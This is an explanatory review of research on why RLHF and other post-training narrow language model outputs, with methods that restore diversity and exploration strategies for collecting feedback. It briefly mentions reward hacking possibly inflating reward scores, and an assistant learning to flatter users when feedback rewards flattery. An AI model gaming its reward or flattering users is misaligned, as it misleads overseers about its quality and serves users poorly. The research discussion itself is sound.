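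One study collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used a language model to label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and another 33 comparisons were less common.

The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 across all responses but only 1.9 among those that committed to one metaphor, 85% of which used the river. Another 132 responses each offered several metaphors, and most of these responses came from five of the models. The measured diversity therefore depends on whether variety within a response counts.

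Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 responses from 43 of their original models. The river appeared in 90% of these responses and weaving in 3.3%. One clustering method found more than 40 groups in them, another found five and a third found four, so a number of clusters means little unless the method is also given. None of the methods found two groups at its main settings.

The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the responses were even less varied than two sizeable clusters would be, since nine out of ten used the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute this, but they do dispute that the example is typical. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they had chosen in advance, which included love, travel and the internet.

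Their broader objection is to the standard of comparison. Responses to different queries share almost nothing, so any two sensible answers to the same query will look alike by comparison. The researchers therefore measured the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model labeled the texts to identify different ideas and 0.72 when the researchers clustered the embeddings instead, compared with about 0.11 for responses to different prompts.

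The table compares these pairs with the original paper's figures for all pairs of responses to the same prompt. Those figures come from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety.

| Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to text labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to clustering | 61% | 32% |

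Passing a similarity threshold of 0.8 is weak evidence that two responses express the same idea, because 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also passed it. Still, the rate among all pairs was two to three times as high.

That residual effect does not show that models are more repetitive than people. People answering the same prompt would also produce some pairs with the same idea, which would raise the overall rate in the same way. The comparison could also make models look more varied than they are, because the pairs with different ideas came from models too. If models share a style when they write about the same topic, the baseline already includes that style.

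Schaeffer and colleagues also challenge Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that developers need to preserve diversity during training. Jiang and colleagues drew this conclusion because min-p had not removed the repetition. But the failure of one sampling method is poor evidence about other methods, and human evaluations of min-p had already shown no clear gain in diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt instead. One of their five rewordings, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, nearly tripled the effective rank of the pooled responses, from 44 to 120. Effective rank applies the exponential of entropy to embeddings to estimate how many independent directions they spread in.

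The increase in the variety of ideas was less clear. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance, and the share of responses that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good. Prompting clearly changes the text and makes the most common idea less frequent, but it may not add many new ideas.

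Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the division into rivers and weavers may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variation in creative writing.

### Comparing models with people

People who make the hivemind argument fear that AI will replace varied human expression with something narrower. Testing this requires human answers to the same prompts, which the original paper doesn't include. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus. A model that keeps choosing the river may therefore be reproducing a human habit. People asked to complete "as busy as a ..." would also give many identical answers.

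Human answers have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the results as a baseline.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared how similar models' answers are to each other with how similar people's answers are, using answers that volunteers had written for OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers each, and 50 responses per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people.

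Davey and colleagues defend comparing one model with several people because people normally hear from many others but consult the same assistant, though the comparison may seem unfair since nobody asked the same person 50 times. If a thousand people ask one assistant for advice instead of their friends, the relevant change is from 0.657 to 0.857. This gap appeared in all 13 languages, under two other embedding models, and under a measure that counts shared four-character strings.

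Models as a group also gave more similar answers than people as a group (0.750 compared with 0.657), and this held in every language except Basque. But this evidence is weaker. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones (2,337 characters on average compared with 585), and length can affect similarity. Cutting responses to 500 characters hardly changed the gap for a single model, but the researchers did not repeat that check for this comparison, which they calculated with only one embedding model.

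The smallest models scored as diverse in Japanese and Basque because they produced incoherent strings of characters. More generally, a model's responses tended to be less varied in languages it translated into well. This is a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat a high diversity score as a sign of quality.

Together, these studies establish that models concentrate heavily on one idea for some prompts, and they make it likely that one assistant offers less variety than a group of people would. The size of that difference across the requests people actually make is still unknown. Three volunteers per prompt are too few to reveal the many less common ideas people have, and Davey and colleagues tested none of the proprietary models behind the most popular assistants.

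Even with a larger human sample, it would be uncertain how well the automatic measures capture diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tevet and Berant in which embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of diversity in content but did worse than human raters. Using a language model as the judge is also a problem because such models tend to prefer text that resembles their own. Schaeffer and colleagues propose collecting human judgements of how similar responses are and testing each automatic measure against them, using the open-ended requests that people now send.

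Differences in values are even harder to detect this way. The secular and religious replies to the mourner are both short, gentle and about grief, so an embedding model might score them as similar even though one of them is useless to the mourner. Measuring that difference requires labelling the values themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did when they compared 21 models.

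## Why training on feedback narrows responses, and methods that counter it

Language models write less varied text after developers turn them into assistants. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provided early systematic evidence that RLHF contributes to this loss. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train a LLaMA model to imitate sample summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained it by RLHF, using a reward model built from about 64,000 comparisons, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both versions.

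After RLHF, a model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. GPT-4 also rated them better, even when the model summarised news articles instead of Reddit posts. But a measure of whether the summaries contradicted each other hardly changed, and early tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference in diversity between the model before and after RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, work poorly on long answers.

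### The optimal policy

The RLHF objective explains why such narrowing is likely. For a single prompt, it is the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Because $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

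This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The total $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

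For any two responses, $Z$ cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

In the grief example, 70% of mourners prefer the secular reply, so the difference in rewards under the Bradley-Terry model is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$. The last factor becomes $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy gives each reply half the time, the optimal policy depends on $\beta$ as follows.

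| $\beta$ | Share of secular replies | Mourners who receive the religious reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16 in 100 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1 in about 4,800 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99999% | 1 in about 23 million |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that if a share $p$ of people prefer one of two responses, its optimal probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the ratio of the majority's share to the minority's to a power between 10 and 100.

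The same arithmetic applies to preferences that hardly matter to anyone. If 55% of people like "I'm so sorry" slightly better than "My condolences", the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ uses "I'm so sorry" 88% of the time.

The result assumes that there are only two possible responses, although Slocum and colleagues also prove a version for more. It also assumes that the reward model reproduces the pooled votes exactly and that the developer does not rescale its output, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Finally, it assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real training may stop well before that. Kirk and colleagues found that both quality and variety fell when they increased $\beta$, although in theory this should have kept their model closer to the more varied supervised version.

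*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that every response the reference policy can produce keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true if collapse means that other responses become impossible, but it doesn't help the mourners who prefer the religious reply if only one person in 4,800 receives it.

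Amplifying the majority's preference is sometimes appropriate. If the 30% had pressed the wrong button, an assistant that always gave the secular reply would correct their errors. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and note that much of this is thought to be noise.

### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the two jobs that the KL penalty does. It rewards variety, and it also keeps the policy close to the reference:

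$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The other term is larger when the policy favours responses that are common under the reference model. Standard RLHF multiplies both by $\beta$, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the policy move further from the reference also weakens the reward for variety.

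Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy a separate weight, $\alpha$. With two responses, the optimal probability is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 restores the 70:30 split if the reference is even. The method also helps when the reference is lopsided. If the reference gives the religious reply only 5% of the time, standard RLHF with $\beta=1$ would give it about 2% of the time, and the new method with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ would give it 24%.

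Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. When they asked a conventionally trained version for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, it kept writing about a Dr. Amelia. The usual way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more, but some degenerated into non-words. Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$ varied the characters with much less damage to the prose, because it flattens the probabilities of whole responses while keeping their order, so the best response remains the most likely.

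Quality still suffers when $\alpha$ is large, and the researchers got the best results between the standard setting, $\alpha=\beta$, and the proportional one, $\alpha=1$. A setting in that range can make stories noticeably more varied and still leave most of the majority's amplified advantage in place. For example, if $\beta$ were 0.1 and $\alpha$ were 0.2, the secular reply would still make up 98.6% of responses.

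### A liking for typical text

Responses can also narrow when people have no substantive disagreement, because readers tend to prefer text that feels familiar. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and more readily believe statements that are easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this creates a typicality bias in preference data. They model the reward as the true quality of a response plus a bonus for how probable it is under a base model, which has learned only to predict text:

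$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\tau\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

A positive weight $\tau$ means that people rate typical text higher than its quality warrants. The researchers estimated $\tau$ using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated $\tau$ was 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another, each with a margin of 0.07.

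Inserting this reward into the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\tau/\beta}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good responses, the exponent alone determines how much training sharpens the base model's probabilities. With $\tau=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6.7, so if a base model writes two equally good coffee jokes 60% and 40% of the time, the trained model writes the first one 94% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured typicality per token and on the scale of HelpSteer's ratings, which may differ from the scale of a trained reward model.

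The test provides evidence that annotators prefer typical text, but it doesn't establish that this preference is a bias. If two responses are equally correct but the more conventional one is easier to follow, it deserves a higher helpfulness rating. The evidence comes from annotators rather than users, though users who click quickly would probably share any preference for familiar text.

The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no further training. The user or an application asks for five coffee jokes with their probabilities instead of a single joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reason that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution produces something close to the range the model learned before it was trained as an assistant. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average probabilities were close to the states'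 frequencies in a large collection of web text, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

In creative writing, the method increased an embedding measure of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under direct requests. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 after direct requests, 2.93 after requests for a plain list, and 3.01 when the request also asked for probabilities. Nearly all of the gain came from asking for several jokes at once. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems, where the ratings for the same three kinds of request were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

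*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) provides an independent check, using simple questions with many valid answers. GPT-4o, allowed up to 100 answers, covered 92.8% of the valid ones when simply asked for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. When the instructions were in the system prompt, as in the original method, coverage fell to 76.3% without probabilities and 77.6% with them. A small Llama model did slightly better when asked for probabilities. Listing facts differs from writing poems, but a plain request for several answers should be the standard of comparison.

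The basic version of verbalized sampling moderately lowered quality scores in creative writing, though less in larger models. Versions that let the model reason first, or that asked for further batches in the same conversation, sometimes improved quality in the larger models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept each batch small because quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once. A language model assigned the quality scores, so they may not match readers' judgments.

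### Several good responses, one winner

Even if annotators had no typicality bias, the training objective could favour one of several good responses. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that narrow output is often the correct solution to the objective developers set, so a better optimisation algorithm would not remove it. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, as in the grief example. When two responses earn exactly the same reward, the optimal policy keeps whatever imbalance the reference model had between them.

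Suppose mourners were evenly divided but the reference gave the secular reply 95% of the time. The optimal policy would also give it 95% of the time, whatever the penalty weight $\beta$. Reversing the direction of the usual KL divergence doesn't reliably produce variety either.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, raises the rewards of rarer good responses until the optimal policy gives them the same probability as a good response that is common under the reference. In the example with the 95:5 reference and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the religious reply would need an extra reward of $0.1\times\ln(95/5)$, or about 0.29. The researchers report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, equal probability may not be the right goal, because if both replies count as good, each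 gets half of the responses even when 70% of mourners prefer one.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a further problem, which is that a policy learns from the responses it samples, so common responses get more of the updates. Suppose an assistant gives one good reply 50% of the time, another equally good reply 30% of the time, and a useless reply 20% of the time. If good replies earn 1 and the useless one earns 0, the average reward is 0.8 and each good reply beats it by 0.2. The upward push on each good reply is its probability times that advantage, which is 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The first reply pulls further ahead, so its next push is even larger relative to the second's.

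The loop operates only when some replies earn less reward than others. If every reply earned the same reward, none would beat the average and training would change nothing. A KL penalty also counters the loop, because the optimal policy under this penalty keeps equally rewarded responses in the same ratio as the reference model. The danger is therefore greatest when developers use a very weak penalty or none.

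Sinha and colleagues remove the loop by dividing each reward by how often the same outcome appears in the current batch of samples. In theory, the policy then learns to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. On a small grid with several equally good destinations, their method found all of them, while the standard algorithm concentrated on one. They also tested it on puzzles with several valid solutions and on molecular design.

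This method would be harder to apply to conversation, because two condolences are rarely identical and someone would have to decide which ones count as the same outcome. Bradley-Terry rewards also have no natural zero, since only the differences between them matter. If each reply's probability were proportional to its reward, adding ten points to both rewards in the grief example would make the two replies nearly equally likely.

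### Rewarding the rare and the unfamiliar

*Diverse Preference Optimization* addresses the same problem by changing how winning and losing responses are chosen for training. Ordinary preference training often contrasts the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead sample a pool of responses, score them with a reward model, and set a margin. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the margin is 20%, every response above 8 can win and every response below 2 can lose. They then choose the most unusual response in the high-scoring group as the winner and the least unusual one in the low-scoring group as the loser. Training on these pairs makes rare good responses more likely and common poor ones less likely.

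When the researchers asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to invent people, it named more than one in ten of them Astrid. Their method produced up to 45.6% more variety in names, cities and occupations than conventional preference training, with a better quality score. In a second task, where the model suggested five keywords for a story with a given title, variety rose by 74.6% and quality was similar to that of standard methods.

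These tasks are much simpler than giving advice or writing a full story. The quality scores also came from a reward model, and such models are less reliable when several responses are about equally good. The margin also matters for minorities, because the religious reply can win only if its lower average score falls within the margin. A response that most people actively dislike would still lose.

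*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for unfamiliar text during RLHF. As the assistant writes, a small network predicts the assistant's next internal state from its current state and the token it has just chosen. A large prediction error suggests that the text is unfamiliar, and the assistant gets a bonus in proportion to the error. It gets no bonus when it picks the token it considered most likely. The small network keeps learning, so a phrase that was once surprising gradually stops earning the bonus.

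With the bonus, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters used 33% more distinct word sequences in Reddit summaries than it did after ordinary RLHF. The summaries' average similarity in meaning fell only from 0.70 to 0.67, compared with 0.54 before RLHF. The bonus recovered a little over a third of the variety in word sequences lost to RLHF, but less than a fifth of the variety in meaning. It recovered much less of either in a larger Gemma model.

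Reward scores mostly held steady or rose, with slight drops for two models on general instructions. But these scores are weak evidence of quality, because Sun and colleagues computed them with the same reward model they had used in training, so reward hacking could have inflated them. On a separate conversation test, GPT-4 scored their models higher than ordinary RLHF models.

### Narrowing before any feedback

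Much of the loss of diversity can occur before developers use any preference data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and contested questions about values.

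The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models. The Instruct models started from the first Think checkpoint but learned from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A further group, RL-Zero, skipped imitation and preference training. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

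| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety while learning to imitate two teacher models, so there was little left for preference training to remove. The Instruct models kept more variety at that stage and then lost more during preference training. Responses often kept varying in wording while converging in meaning. In one creative writing test, the Think models' score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

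Some of this loss was desirable, because wrong answers add variety too. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, about 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. Training also made the stories much better, according to a language model judge that preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety in stories but won only about half of these comparisons.

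The study tests human feedback only indirectly, because GPT models judged some of the preference pairs and the final stage rewarded answers that a program could check, without a KL penalty. Even so, the results show that most variety can be lost at stages other than reinforcement learning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked for poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, a model family built on Llama. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference optimisation.

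Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot restore the lost variety, but their evidence is narrower. Diversity did not recover when they switched off the Think models' written reasoning. With Tulu 3, verbalized sampling brought diversity in poems back to about 30%, roughly two-thirds of the base model's level, so a different prompt could still recover at least some of the variety.

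Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides how often two of a model's responses to a prompt match by how often two human responses match. The model is too narrow if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. If mourners chose between the two replies, two random choices would match 58% of the time. An assistant that gave each reply half the time would match itself 50% of the time, for a ratio of 0.86. It would be too varied because it would give the religious reply more often than people want it.

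Three of the four small assistant models tested were too narrow on public opinion surveys, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the measure was how similar the solutions were rather than whether they matched exactly, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on more human responses moved the ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below.

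This fits the Olmo results, since an assistant that imitates two models learns their range of responses. Imitating many people can teach it a human range, but that does not prevent majority amplification, because further training on pooled comparisons with a small $\beta$ would still favour the secular reply almost every time.

### When users ask for another view

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual choice over the wishes of the group. They then asked the models new questions, sometimes with an explicit instruction to answer from one side or the other.

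GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model could all follow either instruction at first. With supervised fine-tuning, they soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions when given no instruction. As training continued, they also got worse at answering from the opposing side on request. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation had similar effects, which were stronger when the KL penalty was weaker. The decline also appeared in answers that the models wrote in their own words, but later in training.

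Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that identification task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. The experiment was deliberately more extreme than commercial training, in which assistants learn from many values at once and seldom from data that always favours one side. It still suggests how a mourner could state a preference for religious comfort and receive a poor version of it.

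Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy for the default. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and a language model judges which perspective each response expresses. Training then maximises reward while keeping the proportions close to those specified. In their experiments, this raised the reward on one question of values and moved the balance of views on another closer to its target. The method preserves the optimal policy's choice among responses within each perspective, but the developer has to choose the proportions. In the grief example, a 70:30 target would bring back the religious reply, but not necessarily for the mourners who want it.

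## Exploration: varying responses in order to learn

If the assistant gives grieving users only the secular reply, feedback can't show whether another reply would be better. To find out, the developer has to give some people a response of unknown value, and some of them will get a worse answer than they would have otherwise.

### Regret

Computer scientists study this trade-off with a model called the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines that look alike but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes an algorithm that picks one option (an arm) in each round and observes the reward for that option only. A news site that shows a reader one headline finds out whether the reader clicked on it, but learns nothing about the headlines it didn't show. If the site always shows the same headline, it can't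 find out whether another would do better.

The usual measure of an algorithm's performance is its regret, the reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best option, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $t$.

Suppose response A gets a thumbs-up in 5% of conversations, which the developer knows from long use. Response B is new, and its rate may be either 4% or 8%. The developer expects 10,000 more conversations and uses B in the first 1,000. If B's true rate is 4%, the developer loses 10 expected thumbs-up during the trial (1,000 × 1%) and then goes back to A. If the true rate is 8%, the developer gains 30 during the trial and another 270 by using B in the remaining 9,000 conversations, for a total of 300.

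| Expected regret, in thumbs-up | B earns 4% | B earns 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 0 | 300 |
| Try B in the first 1,000 conversations | 10 | 0 |

The possible gain is 30 times the possible loss, so the trial is worthwhile as long as B has more than about a 3.2% chance (10/310) of being the better response.

These calculations assume that the trial reveals which rate is true. With 1,000 conversations it almost certainly will, since B should get about 40 thumbs-up in one case and 80 in the other. A developer who adopts B if it gets at least 60 will decide wrongly less than 1% of the time. A trial of 100 conversations would risk only one thumbs-up instead of 10, but the expected totals would be 4 and 8, and the developer would decide wrongly by chance about one time in five.

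### Exploring where the reward model is uncertain

A developer could skip the planned trial and let an algorithm use whichever response has the best record so far. This greedy strategy can fail through bad luck. Even if B's true rate is 8%, it has a 19% chance of earning no thumbs-up in its first 20 conversations. The algorithm would then return to A and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

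The simplest remedy is to pick an option at random some of the time. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this with exploration that adapts to the data already collected. Suppose another response, C, has earned a thumbs-up in 1% of 100,000 past conversations. If an algorithm divides 1,000 exploratory conversations evenly between B and C, the 500 that use C will earn, on average, 20 fewer thumbs-up than A would have, and will reveal almost nothing new.

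An upper-confidence-bound algorithm avoids this waste. It scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. B gets a large bonus because nobody has tried it, while C gets a tiny one. With $K$ options, the algorithm's regret grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$, the best rate any algorithm can guarantee. Quadrupling the number of conversations only about doubles the regret, so the average loss per conversation keeps falling. Thompson sampling, another common method, randomly draws a reward for each option from the values that are plausible given the data so far, then picks the option with the highest draw.

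An assistant can write a practically unlimited number of responses, so an algorithm can't track each one separately. It needs a reward model that can estimate its own uncertainty about responses it has never seen. One solution is an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random settings and learn from the same feedback. Their estimates tend to agree where the feedback is enough to determine the reward and to differ elsewhere.

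Suppose every member of the ensemble predicts that 70% of people will choose the secular reply to the message about a loss over the religious one. For another pair of replies to the same message, half of the members predict that 90% will choose the first reply, and the other half predict 10%. The variance of the predictions is zero for the first pair and 0.16 for the second, so the algorithm would select the second for human feedback. Raising the sampling temperature would vary the replies regardless of how much the members' predictions differ.

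The example also shows a limit of exploring only to reduce uncertainty. The ensemble has already learned how mourners split overall between the secular and religious replies, so an algorithm that explores this way will stop showing the pair. But the next mourner's choice is still hard to predict, and 30% of mourners still want the religious reply.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) compared four ways of choosing which responses to show. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidates for each prompt, and an algorithm chose two for comparison. The standard method picked two at random. Another favoured candidates with high predicted rewards, and it worked best among the methods that ignored uncertainty. A third, called infomax, chose the pair on which the predictions varied most. The fourth, double Thompson sampling, drew two plausible versions of the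 reward model and took the response that each scored highest.

Double Thompson sampling needed the fewest comparisons to reach high performance. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax can waste comparisons refining its estimate of a response that earlier feedback has shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that still have some chance of being the best. The experiment updated only the reward model, not the language model, and a simulator made all the choices.

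### A tenfold saving in labels

Several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind later applied the idea to a full training loop. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. Their procedure repeats the following steps:

1. The assistant takes a batch of 64 prompts and writes 16 responses to each. It draws every token from the five most likely ones, so the responses differ.
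2. A reward model with an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the winner of each of the 120 possible pairs. The networks share most of their parameters, which keeps the extra cost low.
3. For each prompt, the algorithm selects the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most and requests a choice between the two responses.
4. The choices update the main reward estimate and each network in the ensemble.
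5. The updated reward model then adjusts the assistant, which writes the responses for the next batch.

This is the same infomax rule that had weaker results in the earlier study. Its drawback may matter less when an improving assistant generates the candidates, since fewer of them will be plainly bad.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water expressed a positive or a negative sentiment. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Choosing between them would show only which wording people like. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral." because that choice bears on which answer people consider right.

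When earlier methods updated the assistant after every batch, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an "affirmative nudge", a small positive constant added to the training signal for each response. Without the nudge, the signal is the response's predicted chance of beating its rival minus one half, so a response with a 60% chance gets +0.1 and its rival gets −0.1. A nudge of 0.01, chosen here for illustration, would change these to +0.11 and −0.09.

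The comparison method, offline RLHF, collected all its choices between responses from the original assistant, trained a reward model on them, and only then trained the assistant. The new procedure matched offline RLHF's win rate at 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000. The win rate is the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained assistant's response to the original's.

The tenfold saving is the combined effect of exploration and continuous updating. To separate them, Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated the assistant after every batch but chose two of the 16 responses at random. This version also did much better than offline RLHF, but not as well as the version that chose informative pairs. Part of the saving therefore comes from learning about the assistant's current responses, which requires no estimate of uncertainty.

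The paper also projects that a million choices would give the new procedure the performance that offline RLHF would reach with a billion, a thousandfold saving. Nobody has run that experiment. The researchers fitted the same kind of curve to each method's results:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

Here $w$ is the win rate after $n$ choices, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated separately for each method. The formula assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, although either could level off sooner. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices in the experiment, so a small error in the curve's slope would greatly change the estimated saving.

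A more basic limitation is that a reward model, rather than people, chose between these responses. Google had built the reward model on its larger Gemini 1.5 Pro model and trained it on real human feedback. The same reward model also produced the final win rates, so the assistant was evaluated by the model it had learned to satisfy. Like any Bradley-Terry model, the reward model could not represent a group of people who always want the religious reply.

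The final test didn't measure variety either, because the assistant always took the most likely token and so gave exactly one response to each prompt. The variation among the 16 candidates was used only during training, to help the algorithm learn which response to settle on. The study provides good evidence that exploration can help an assistant learn a feedback signal faster. Whether people benefit depends on the signal, because if it rewards flattery, the assistant can learn to flatter them faster.

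### Evidence from video recommendations

The best evidence on exploration with real users comes from recommender systems. According to *Competing Bandits* (2020), many online platforms deliberately make choices that may be worse for the current user in order to gain information. However, the long-term benefits are hard to measure.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, studied a short-video platform with billions of users. They report that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no change in engagement, or a decline, because unfamiliar videos are less likely to appeal at first. Such tests also understate the benefit, because once the exploring version has made an obscure video popular, the ordinary version can recommend it too.

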